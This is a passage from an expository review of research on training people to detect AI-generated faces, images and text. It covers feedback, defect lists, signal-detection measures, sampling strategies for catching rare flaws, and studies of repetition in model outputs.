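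The two sections also differed in other ways. Full credit in the second section required 500 points, or about 240 rounds at the overall average of 2.08 points, so these students had reason to practise for much more than half an hour. After 50 rounds, players could choose their own type of text. Recipes were the most popular choice and the easiest to judge, so scores could have risen late in the game without any learning. Some students discovered that they could collect points by always choosing the last sentence, and the researchers had to filter out their answers. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign students to get the guide, the incentive, both or neither, and keep the texts and the number of rounds the same.

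### Sensitivity, criterion and confidence

Feedback can improve people's scores without improving their ability to tell the items apart. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 people in total, about half of whom got feedback after each trial of a perceptual task. Feedback had no effect on sensitivity, even after seven days of training, but it reduced response bias and brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

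People's criterion can also shift without any change in how things look to them. Gao (2024) showed people pairs of faces at the edge of their vision, a set-up that makes ordinary faces look grotesque, and asked whether either of the last two was really distorted. At first, people said yes too often. This bias faded over the session, although the illusion was as strong as ever in a separate test. The early bias towards "fake" on Kamali and colleagues' website may have faded for the same reason.

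The gains with Czech texts and StyleGAN faces don't fit this explanation, since a shift in criterion couldn't improve scores on pairs of texts, and false alarms on the faces stayed level. The difference may lie in what people know at the start. In a typical perceptual experiment, participants know which feature to judge, and the difficulty is seeing it. Someone looking for AI text can see that one passage reads more smoothly, but may not know whether smoothness points to a machine or a person. Feedback can correct a mistaken assumption about this, which would raise measured sensitivity even if the person notices the same features as before. This is conjecture, though the readers who were wrong most of the time make it plausible.

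Confidence can mislead even when average accuracy is above chance. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, average confidence on a seven-point scale was about the same with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.3). Without feedback, each step up the scale went with 13% lower odds of being right, and people who chose the top of the scale were right less than half the time. With feedback, higher confidence no longer went with lower accuracy, and the most confident answers were much more accurate. The evidence that feedback made confidence a good guide to accuracy is weaker, because the overall link between the two in that group fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.086).

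Training can target confidence separately from performance. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, one group got feedback over eight sessions on how well their confidence matched their performance, while another got feedback only on their performance. The two groups did about equally well at the task, but only the first became better calibrated, and the improvement carried over to a memory test. But *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning* found that sensitivity and confidence rose together during training while people became no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This is a problem for checking AI output because people usually recheck the items they feel unsure about.

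### When feedback should work

None of these experiments varied the conditions for learning one at a time, so any explanation of why their results conflict is partly guesswork. Some of those conditions can still be inferred from how feedback works. Judges learn whether their answer was right and have to work out which feature of the item would have revealed the correct answer.

People can learn from feedback only if some feature consistently accompanies the same label. Milička and colleagues took all their AI texts from one version of GPT-4o and set it to choose the most probable next word every time, so its habits probably recurred from pair to pair. Similarly, one program did all the object removal on Deep Angel. But Nightingale and Farid's fakes had no obvious artifacts, as Chen and colleagues note, which may be why 128 rounds of feedback produced no visible improvement beyond the tutorial's.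 Cues can also become outdated. The first StyleGAN sometimes left blobs in its pictures and later versions didn't, as Hulzebosch and colleagues point out, so anyone who had learned to look for blobs would have had to learn new cues.

Learning can carry over to items people haven't seen. In *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues (2014) found this when people judged whether two photographs showed the same stranger, but other experiments on that task found no improvement from feedback.

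People need more trials to learn a less reliable cue. If the harder passage is the human one in 70% of pairs overall, a reader who keeps count has a 96% chance of seeing that result in a majority of 17 pairs. If the true rate is 55%, the chance is only 66%, and the reader would need about 300 pairs to raise it to 96%. Real readers do worse because they don't keep count and have many possible cues to consider. Ten rounds of Real or Fake Text may therefore have been too few for players to learn a cue.

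The feedback also has to be correct, which is harder to ensure in error detection than in source detection. Someone given a mistaken verdict on a legal memo or a code change would learn to trust the wrong cue. An RLHF rater who hears only whether other raters agreed would learn to match their judgments, even when they all miss a flaw.

Judges can sometimes tell without feedback whether something is AI-generated. A viewer who recognizes an AI image by its extra finger may then notice that the skin looks waxy too. This could be why Asher and Hibbard, in *No effect of feedback, level of processing or stimulus presentation protocol*, found that feedback made no difference to perceptual learning when easy and difficult trials were mixed. Frequent chatbot users who detect AI text well without formal feedback may have had similar help, since they know the source of the text they ask a chatbot to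 write.

Finally, the judge has to be able to see the cue and has to look at it. Hulzebosch and colleagues showed some faces at full size and others at a quarter of the width, and people caught 77% of the large fakes but 54% of the small ones. That difference was bigger than the one feedback made. Motivation probably matters too, since the crowd workers had little reason to study the answers. Even a motivated judge who is told an answer was wrong may look at the wrong part of the picture and learn nothing, whereas a tutorial or worked example can show where the flaw is.

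## Experiments on teaching people what to look for

Researchers have tried teaching people four things: lists of typical defects, labelled examples, how the images are made, and overall impressions such as how symmetrical a face looks. Many courses combine these. Nearly all the experiments test source detection, mostly with faces. The results range from no clear gain to a doubling of accuracy.

### Lists of defects

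The simplest training is a written list of flaws to look for. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) that compared three short courses on fake faces. One group read about common rendering flaws, another read the same advice and got reminders during the test, and a third saw AI faces labelled as such. All three groups were right about 60% of the time, compared with 51% for untrained people, and the differences weren't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that such courses are useless, because a nine-point gain would be respectable in this field and the study may have been too small to confirm it.

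Lists and examples didn't help much with text either, at least with early models. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark and colleagues (2021) tried to teach people to recognise passages by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with detailed instructions, annotated examples, or human and AI passages side by side. Untrained people did no better than guessing. Training raised accuracy to 55% at best, and the improvement wasn't significant across stories, news articles and recipes. Milička and colleagues' Czech readers later reached 65% with feedback alone, so text from a newer model isn't necessarily harder to learn to recognise.

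The way a course presents its list may matter as much as the list itself. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five courses or to none. Three of the courses used the same five hints, which cover the types of flaw that Kamali and colleagues had catalogued (anatomy, style, function, physics and culture):

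- One group only read the hints.
- Another saw each hint with an example, such as a saucer floating under a cup with no hand holding it.
- Another played a game in which they had 30 seconds to click on the flaw in each picture.

The remaining two courses gave no hints. One gave people feedback on ten images, and the other was a paragraph about how image generators learn. Everyone then judged ten fakes and five real photographs. The courses raised accuracy on fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in the real photographs.

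The "up to" figure is the largest of five estimates, so it is likely to be partly luck. The experiment could also have missed a small loss of trust in real photographs. Geissler and colleagues calculated that it could reliably detect differences of about a third of a standard deviation, which is at least six or seven points here because each person judged only five real photographs.

In other experiments, trust in real images clearly fell. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) had 184 people judge 16 faces, half of them fake, for up to 15 seconds each. A random half of the people then took a course while the others had an optional coffee break, before everyone judged 16 more faces. The course taught people to inspect a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and showed them examples of odd skin, mismatched earrings, and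 glasses that merge into the head.

After training, people caught 79% of the fakes, up from 57%, but their accuracy on real faces fell from 78% to 63%. The comparison group, who drank coffee, hardly changed on either measure. Overall, the trained group finished 2.79 points ahead, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). The test used equal numbers of real and fake faces. If only one face in ten had been fake, the same accuracy rates would have put the trained group at about 76% correct before the course and 65% after it.

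Gray and colleagues found a larger improvement from training that took only about five minutes. They tested ordinary participants and "super-recognisers", who score far above average on tests of matching and remembering faces. Participants saw six AI faces with the flaw pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the flaws again. StyleGAN3 generated the fake faces in the test.

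Ordinary participants caught 31% of the fakes without training, and a separate group caught 51% after taking the course. Super-recognisers caught 41% without training and 64% with it. According to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, false alarm rates barely differed, at 46% without training and 49% with it for ordinary participants, and 39% and 37% for super-recognisers. The course therefore helped both groups, but it only brought ordinary participants up to the level of guessing.

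Gray and colleagues predicted that super-recognisers would gain less from a course about rendering flaws if their advantage came from spotting those flaws. They gained about as much as everyone else, which suggests they were using some other cue. The course also made people slower. Ordinary participants took 3.0 seconds per face with training and 1.6 without, and super-recognisers took 4.3 and 2.2. Some of the benefit may have come from looking longer, which people could do without a course.

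### A half-hour class for intelligence analysts

Most of these experiments use volunteers with nothing at stake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on training 32 analysts who work for the US government. The analysts judged 40 images with no time limit, took a 30-minute remote class, and judged 40 more, yielding 2,544 usable judgments. The class covered the same five types of flaw, using 50 AI images and 7 real ones. The real ones had ordinary defects, such as poor focus or compression, to show that a defect doesn't prove an image is AI-generated.

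The researchers split the images into two sets, A and B. They randomly assigned some analysts to judge set A before the class and set B after it, and the others to do the reverse. This method, called counterbalancing, should cancel out any difference in difficulty between the sets, because each set is judged by both trained and untrained analysts. Without it, higher scores on an easier second set could be mistaken for an effect of the class.

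In the published result, accuracy rose by 9 points from 72% (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4). It supposedly rose by 14.2 points on real photographs (interval 0.7 to 27.7) and by a non-significant 4 points on AI images. If so, a class about AI flaws mainly taught people to trust real photographs, which would be unusual.

These figures appear to come from the wrong term in the analysis. Let a and b be the accuracy of untrained analysts on sets A and B, and let t be the gain from training. The two groups then change as follows:

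- Set A first: (b + t) − a
- Set B first: (a + t) − b

The average of the two changes is t, the effect of the class. The paper instead reports the difference between them, 2(a − b), which is twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets and does not depend on t.

The results for portraits confirm that something is wrong. The same method yields a training effect of 39.8 points on portraits, but the analysts already judged these with 69.3% accuracy before the class, so an effect that large would raise their accuracy to an impossible 109%.

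Averaging the changes over the two orders instead, using the paper's published coefficients, gives a gain of about 5.5 points overall, with about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones. These corrected rates imply that sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.38, with a slight shift towards answering "AI". The paper's separate signal detection analysis, which does average over the two orders, found a similar rise of 0.36 and a slight, non-significant shift in the same direction.

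The correction also narrows the intervals, because the average of two changes is half as uncertain as their difference. The interval for the overall gain is roughly 2 to 9 points, so the class very probably worked. The interval for the gain on real photographs is about −4 to 10 points, so there may have been no gain on those. The corrected intervals are still wide because there were only 32 analysts, and each judged only about 20 images of each kind before the class and 20 after it.

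Analysts with no background in digital forensics started at 63% and gained 9 percentage points, while those with more than a year of experience in it started at 74% and gained 2. These gains are simple before-and-after differences and need no correction. Each group had only about ten people, so the pattern is tentative.

The analysts' comments are more relevant to finding flaws than their scores are. Analysts could explain why they thought an image was AI-generated, and a language model sorted the 365 explanations by type of flaw. After the class, the share of comments mentioning functional flaws rose from 30% to 39%, while the share mentioning anatomy fell from 58% to 44%. Visitors to the earlier public website had mentioned functional flaws much less often than anatomy. Comments also became more specific. For example, one analyst wrote after the class that "chair seats don't levitate, usually".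 But the sample is small, only 11 analysts commented both before and after the class, and nobody checked whether the flaws they named were really there.

### How the images are made

Geissler and colleagues' paragraph on image generators is based on the idea that people who understand how a fake is made can work out what to look for. Chen and colleagues tested this idea in a more hands-on way. Their 237 participants all judged faces from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, and were randomly assigned to an artifact tutorial, a generation exercise, or both. The tutorial used enlarged examples to explain flaws in accessories, skin texture and backgrounds. In the exercise, people pressed one button to see three real faces and another to see a fake that shared their features, and did this eight times.

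The exercise is closer to a set of labelled examples than to a demonstration of how a GAN works, since a GAN doesn't blend three particular photographs. People still learned from it. In a survey at the end, 54% of those who did only the exercise named at least one of the flaws covered in the tutorial, though they had never seen the tutorial.

Everyone judged 32 faces before training, 32 after one session and 32 after another session of the same type. Averaged over the three groups, the results were:

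| | Before training | After one session | After two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI faces judged correctly | 52% | 71% | 70% |
| Real faces judged correctly | 64% | 59% | 57% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Only the first session helped. There was no untrained group to compare against, so some of that gain could have come from practice, although the experiments that tested practice alone found that it has little effect.

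Repeating the artifact tutorial may have lowered accuracy. In the group that got only the tutorial, accuracy on real faces fell from 59% after one session to 54% after two, while it fell by about one point in the other groups. The drop in that group's overall accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The decline was steepest among people who had scored above the median at the start, whose accuracy on real faces went from 76% to 62% and then to 54%. Part of the first fall is expected, because people picked for a high score usually score lower the next time, but that doesn't explain the second fall. Comparable people who got both kinds of training went from 79% to 67% and then up to 70%.

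Chen and colleagues think the problem was that the tutorial showed only fake faces. People learned what a flawed earring looks like in a fake, but not how odd an earring can look in an ordinary photograph. The generation exercise always showed both real and fake faces.

### Overall impressions

Before training, Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants did worse than chance, picking out the fake only 42% of the time when they saw a real and a fake face side by side. Like the few Czech readers who were wrong most of the time, they must have noticed an actual difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

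In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller and colleagues (2023) proposed that people mistake AI-generated faces for human ones because the generated faces are closer to average than real ones. An image generator is biased towards the most common properties of the faces it learned from, and people tend to take an average, familiar-looking face for a human one. Miller and colleagues also asked people which attributes they had relied on. According to the University of Southampton's outline of a later project, a computer model that used those attributes sorted the faces with 94% accuracy, although the people who had named them could not.

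If this is right, people only need to learn how to interpret what they already see. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, published by Dawel, George and colleagues in June 2026, describes a course based on this idea. In the course, 45 people rated about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Participants were told which faces were AI-generated, but not how the six qualities differed between AI and human faces. Every participant improved when tested on new faces.

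Mean accuracy "nearly doubled", and the researchers' article, *People can learn to spot AI faces*, gives the figures. In one test, people had to pick the AI face out of three, and their average score rose from 40% to 80%. Guessing would score 33%, so they started only seven points above chance. The doubling is partly a product of the test, because accuracy can only double if it starts at 50% or less. Under the standard model, the same people judging single faces would have gone from about 55% to 80%, which is well short of doubling.

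Sensitivity still rose from 0.2 to 1.65, a gain about twice the difference that the five-minute course made to Gray and colleagues' super-recognisers. Dawel and colleagues also gave the test twice to people who had no training in between, and found that practice didn't account for the gain. A Canadian laboratory repeated the experiment with equally strong results, and the course worked online too. After training, people's confidence also began to track their accuracy.

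The hundred labelled faces, rather than the six qualities, may explain some of the improvement, since participants got both. The course also took about an hour, while Gray and colleagues' took five minutes.

DISCERN-AI, a course from the University of Southampton, takes the more direct route of telling people how to reinterpret their impressions. The university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes three parts, which take 15 to 20 minutes:

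1. People learn which of their instincts are backwards. A well-proportioned, familiar face is more likely to be AI-generated, and a memorable one is more likely to be real.
2. They learn about cues that they tend to overlook, such as a very polished image, which points to AI.
3. They learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help either way.

The project plan had people practise each point on a mix of real and AI faces, guessing whether each face was real and then hearing the answer. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with a total of 661 people. People did worse than chance on StyleGAN2 faces before training and in the control groups, but better than chance after training.

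Getting from below chance to above it may take less learning than it seems to. Someone who is wrong 58% of the time can be right 58% of the time by reversing every answer, without noticing anything new. Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants could have improved from 42% to 58% correct on pairs that way, but those who learned about middle teeth and hairlines reached only 48%.

This type of training is also the least relevant to error detection. Symmetry, attractiveness and forgettability aren't flaws in a face, so learning to associate them with AI doesn't teach people to find flaws. Lists of defects produce smaller gains on source tests, but someone who has learned to check whether a chair has legs could use that skill on a picture they already know is AI-generated.

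### Whether training only makes people suspicious

People often object that this training only makes people more suspicious, as the alarming article did in the earlier example. The last column of the table shows what the false alarm rate would be if increased suspicion alone had produced the final hit rate.

| | Hits | False alarms | False alarms if only suspicion had grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, after one session | 52% → 71% | 36% → 41% | 56% |
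| Rehman and colleagues | 57% → 79% | 22% → 37% | 45% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants | 31% → 51% | 46% → 49% | 66% |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 39% → 37% | 62% |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts (corrected) | 78% → 86% | 36% → 33% | 48% |

In every row, people ended up with fewer false alarms than suspicion alone would have caused, so the strong version of the objection is wrong. But it's largely right about Rehman and colleagues' course, where false alarms rose about two-thirds of the way to the predicted level. It's partly right about Chen and colleagues' training and doesn't fit the other two experiments. (These are pooled rates, and Gray and colleagues compared different people with and without training, so small differences shouldn't be taken seriously.)

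Suspicion can't raise scores on tests with a fixed number of fakes, so these tests provide a separate check. In Gray and colleagues' test with pairs, super-recognisers scored 54% without the course and 64% with it, while ordinary participants scored 42% without it and 48% with it. Suspicion can't help in Dawel and colleagues' test with three faces either. The University of Southampton also says that DISCERN-AI raised hits and reduced false alarms, which would rule out suspicion as the explanation for that result.

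The criterion can fall with training even if people call no more real faces fake than before. It is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, and that midpoint moves if training makes fakes look more fake and leaves real faces as they were. Gray and colleagues found that the criterion fell from about 0.3 to zero with training, but this may not mean that people became more suspicious.

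Differences between the courses might explain why some increased false alarms. Both Rehman and colleagues' course and Chen and colleagues' tutorial clearly did, and both taught flaws using fake faces. Gray and colleagues included real faces in their feedback round, and the analysts saw seven real photographs with innocent defects. This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation, although nobody seems to have tested it by comparing two courses that differ only in whether they include real examples. Geissler and colleagues' illustrated hints may be an exception, since they used only fakes and apparently did no harm.

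Bad advice is another likely cause. Rehman and colleagues told people that mismatched halves and unnaturally smooth skin were signs that a face might be AI-generated. But Dawel and colleagues found that AI faces are usually more symmetrical than human ones, so people who looked for mismatched halves would have flagged real faces. DISCERN-AI teaches people to disregard smooth skin. It covers faces generated by StyleGAN2, and half of Rehman and colleagues' fakes came from a tool based on that generator.

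### New generators and the passage of time

Training people to spot particular flaws is of little use if newer images have different ones. The best evidence on whether these skills carry over comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained people only on StyleGAN3 faces but tested them on both StyleGAN3 and StyleGAN2 faces. They concluded that the skills transferred poorly, because over the whole experiment people caught 78% of the StyleGAN3 fakes but only 51% of the StyleGAN2 fakes.

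The results can be read more hopefully. Before training, people caught about 36% of the StyleGAN2 fakes and wrongly flagged 36% of real faces, so they couldn't tell the two apart at all. After one training session, they caught about 59% of the fakes. After accounting for the increase in false alarms, sensitivity to StyleGAN2 faces rose by about 0.45, slightly more than the 0.4 for StyleGAN3 faces. People still did badly on the StyleGAN2 fakes because they had started from a much lower level. But the two generators are closely related, so this is a much easier test than switching to a different type of model.

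Rehman and colleagues tested faces from both a GAN and a diffusion model. Trained people went from catching 25% of the GAN faces to 63%, while greater suspicion alone would explain a rise only to about 41%. They caught 89% of the diffusion faces before the course and 95% after it, which is no more than their extra false alarms would predict. But the diffusion faces left little room for improvement, and each half of the test had only four AI faces of each kind, so the result doesn't show that people can't learn to spot diffusion images. The analysts' class is better evidence that they can, since all of its AI images came from diffusion models. However, its examples came from the same three tools as the test images, so it didn't test whether the training carries over to images from other tools.

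Dawel and colleagues argue that overall impressions should stay useful for longer than lists of defects. Generators keep getting better at hands and earrings, and as Dawel points out in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, fraudsters can avoid pictures with obvious flaws. The tendency of AI faces to look average, by contrast, may come from the way generative models learn. Their argument is plausible but largely untested, because their course and DISCERN-AI both used only StyleGAN faces.

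There are reasons to doubt it. StyleGAN makes faces from random numbers, whereas someone using a current image generator can ask for a crooked nose and bad lighting. A fraudster can also pick the most distinctive of a hundred faces as easily as the least flawed. The cues also depend on the real photographs, not only on the fakes. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) used poor webcam photographs as the real faces and had ChatGPT-4o make fakes in a similar style. Gauthier argues that averageness alone doesn't explain why people find AI faces more real than human ones. DISCERN-AI's advice about polished images would be little help with a set like that.

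Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of training. Meike Ramon, a face-processing researcher who reviewed Gray and colleagues' paper, objected that without a later test their course couldn't count as a lasting intervention. DISCERN-AI has the most encouraging result on retention. In two of its four experiments, people took a shortened course and still did better than chance on a surprise test 20 days later. Without training they would have scored below chance, so they had evidently remembered which way to read the cues. A few simple reversals may be easier to remember than a list of flaws.

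## Comparing many outputs and checking the same output again

Training can make people more likely to catch a flaw when they meet it, but a judge who sees only a few outputs may never meet it. Suppose a flaw has prevalence p, meaning that it appears in a share p of a model's outputs, and a judge catches it with probability h each time it appears. Each output then has a probability ph of producing a catch. If the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one catch in n of them is

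1 − (1 − ph)^n.

A judge can raise this chance by looking longer, which increases h, or by looking at more outputs, which increases n. If the total time is fixed, looking at more outputs leaves less time for each one.

### Skimming many outputs or studying a few

In a hypothetical example, a judge has 600 seconds to look for a flaw that appears in 1% of outputs. The judge catches 72% of flawed items at one second per item, 77% at five and 82% at twenty, which were the hit rates for AI images on Kamali and colleagues' website. The judge also wrongly flags 28% of sound items at one second and 23% at five or twenty, roughly the results for real photographs.

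| Time per item | Items checked | Flawed items expected | Chance of at least one catch | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 600 | 6 | 99% | 166 |
| 5 seconds | 120 | 1.2 | 60% | 27 |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 0.3 | 22% | 7 |

Skimming does much better because the longer looks add so little. When a flaw is rare, the chance of catching it depends mostly on the hit rate per second, so a twenty-second look is worthwhile only if it makes the judge about twenty times as likely to catch the flaw as a one-second look. A longer look can easily help that much with a contradiction in a long answer, but not with a hand that has six fingers.

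But the skimmer flags about 170 items, and only four or so contain the flaw, so someone still has to check the flagged items to find out which ones do.

A judge could look briefly at many items and then recheck the ones they flag. If the judge spends one second on every item and another five on each flagged item, they can get through about 248 items in ten minutes. They would have a 75% chance of flagging at least one flawed item on both looks, with about 16 false alarms remaining, which is better than spending five seconds on every item. However, this calculation assumes that the second judgment is independent of the first, and a real photograph that looks fake at a glance will often still look fake five seconds later.

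The calculations also leave out the time it takes to answer. If each answer takes another three seconds, the three chances in the table fall to 66%, 44% and 19%, and skimming loses much of its advantage. The calculations assume that the judge is as alert on the 600th item as on the first, which is unlikely when flaws are rare.

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. An average hit rate of 72% could mean that every judge catches the flaw 72% of the time, or that 72% of judges always catch it and the rest never do, perhaps because they don't know what the uniform in the picture should look like. In the second case, the chance that a randomly chosen judge catches anything in 600 items is 72%, not 99%, and more items won't raise it, though adding a second judge might.

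A judge who finds nothing has still learned something. If a judge checks n items perfectly, the chance of finding no flaw is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 clean items, a flaw rate of up to about 10% is still plausible, and after 300, a rate of up to about 1%. A judge who catches only 72% of flaws needs about 417 clean items to rule out as much as a perfect judge can with 300. And the rule applies only once someone has dealt with the false alarms, since a judge who flags a quarter of all sound items will almost never see a clean sample.

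### Asking the same question again

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much difference this makes. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same puzzle.

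The researchers collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. From these they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 answers when given four tries at each of the four versions in a family. The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew under the stricter requirement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

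How errors cluster matters to anyone looking for them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try. If its errors were all independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right (four tries at each of four versions of a puzzle) only 49% of the time, but the real figure was 80.5%. Most of the difference comes from repeated tries at the same version. The model got all four tries right on 93.8% of versions, compared with the 84% that independence would predict, so if it answers a question correctly once, it will usually do so again. Errors on different versions of a puzzle are almost independent. If they were fully independent, the model would get all 16 answers right 77.4% of the time (93.8% to the fourth power), which is close to the real 80.5%.

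A tester with time to read four answers is more likely to find an error by asking four versions of a question than by repeating one version. Asking Gemini 4 Carbon the same question four times exposes an error about 6% of the time. Asking four versions once each would expose one about 16% of the time if the versions failed independently, and slightly less often in practice.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several older models had got wrong, so these failure rates aren't typical of easy questions. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, typically taking about a minute over each, so a human checker would sometimes approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. In 40% of the models' failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such mistakes are easy to miss, because a judge who doesn't count the mugs has no reason to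 doubt an answer of five when the right answer is four.

### Repeated images and the birthday paradox

To find out whether a model keeps making the same picture, a judge has to compare its pictures with each other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of pictures. A set of 400 pictures has 79,800 pairs, which would take about 22 hours to view at one second each.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found a way to get by with far fewer comparisons. They wanted to know how many different images a GAN can produce, and used the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday. Their test works as follows:

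1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 or so pairs that are most alike.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to see how often duplicates turn up.

If the model produces N different images, all equally often, the chance of at least one duplicate in a batch is about

1 − e^(−s²/2N).

The test needs few images because doubling the batch roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A few hundred images can therefore reveal repetition in a collection of a hundred thousand.

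Arora and Zhang tried this on a standard GAN trained on over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Using the square of the batch size as a rough limit, Arora and Zhang concluded that the model makes fewer than 160,000 different faces. The formula gives a lower figure, about 115,000, for a 50% chance of a duplicate. With 640 faces the chance rose to 90%, for which the formula gives about 89,000, fairly close to the first estimate. Another type of GAN needed 1,000 faces to reach 50%, which means a limit of a million by the rough rule and about 720,000 by the formula.

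The duplicates weren't copies of training photographs, so someone who checked each face against the training data, a common test at the time, would have found nothing wrong.

The estimate can be far off if a model makes some images much more often than others. An image that makes up 10% of the output has a 61% chance of appearing at least twice in a batch of 20, even if the other 90% never repeats. Arora and Zhang point out that such uneven output would itself be a fault. Missed duplicates matter less, because finding them with a better similarity program could only lower the estimate.

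The human check in step 3 is also necessary. When the researchers tested a GAN trained on bedrooms, the program's closest pairs were alike because the same pattern of noise had corrupted both pictures. They counted 43 such pictures in a batch of 900. With another type of model, the faces were too blurry for people to tell whether two were the same.

### Repeated ideas in text

Two texts can express the same idea in different sentences, so anyone measuring repetition in text has to decide what counts as the same. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in exactly the same direction.

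More than 70 language models each answered 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times per request. For the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity among a model's responses to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as close, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

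A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues mention that responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that. They looked instead at pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different.

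This weakens the original result but doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues found 61% of pairs above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Counting the ideas directly gives clearer evidence of sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and in 90.2% of the 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. Someone who reads three of the newer responses at random has a 90% chance of seeing a river in at least two of them. An ordinary reader could therefore notice the repetition quickly.

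The labels also corrected a mistaken impression from a chart. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the time metaphors in two dimensions and seen a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from Jiang's team. The rest was a long tail of rarer ideas, which a two-dimensional chart can't show because it leaves out most of the variation.

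Whether the river metaphor counts as a flaw depends on what people would write. It's one of the oldest metaphors for time, and neither paper compares the models with human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Responses about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so this example exaggerates the lack of variety.

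The wording of the request also affects how often ideas repeat. Asking for a metaphor in the voice of a poet who avoids clichés, or telling the model to avoid what most models would say, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that had a clear idea. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. A tester who always uses the same plain request may see more repetition than users do, though probably not because the model is unable to produce other ideas.

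### Setting an output beside a better one

Like these researchers, individual judges can't easily tell whether an output is bad without knowing what a good one would look like.

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowd workers rate short stories from 1 to 5. People wrote half of the stories and GPT-2 wrote the other half, which often wandered off topic. Some workers saw only human stories, some saw only GPT-2 stories, and some saw one of each for the same prompt and rated both.

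| | Human story, alone | GPT-2 story, alone | Human story, in a pair | GPT-2 story, in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 2.99 |

The ranges come from running the same task on three different days with different workers. Depending on the day, workers who saw the stories alone rated GPT-2's about as good as human ones. When workers saw them in pairs with human stories, GPT-2's relevance score fell by 0.74 points, about three times the difference between the best and worst days for human stories. The human stories' scores didn't rise, and grammar scores didn't change either. GPT-2's grammar was fine, so workers apparently became harsher only about actual flaws.

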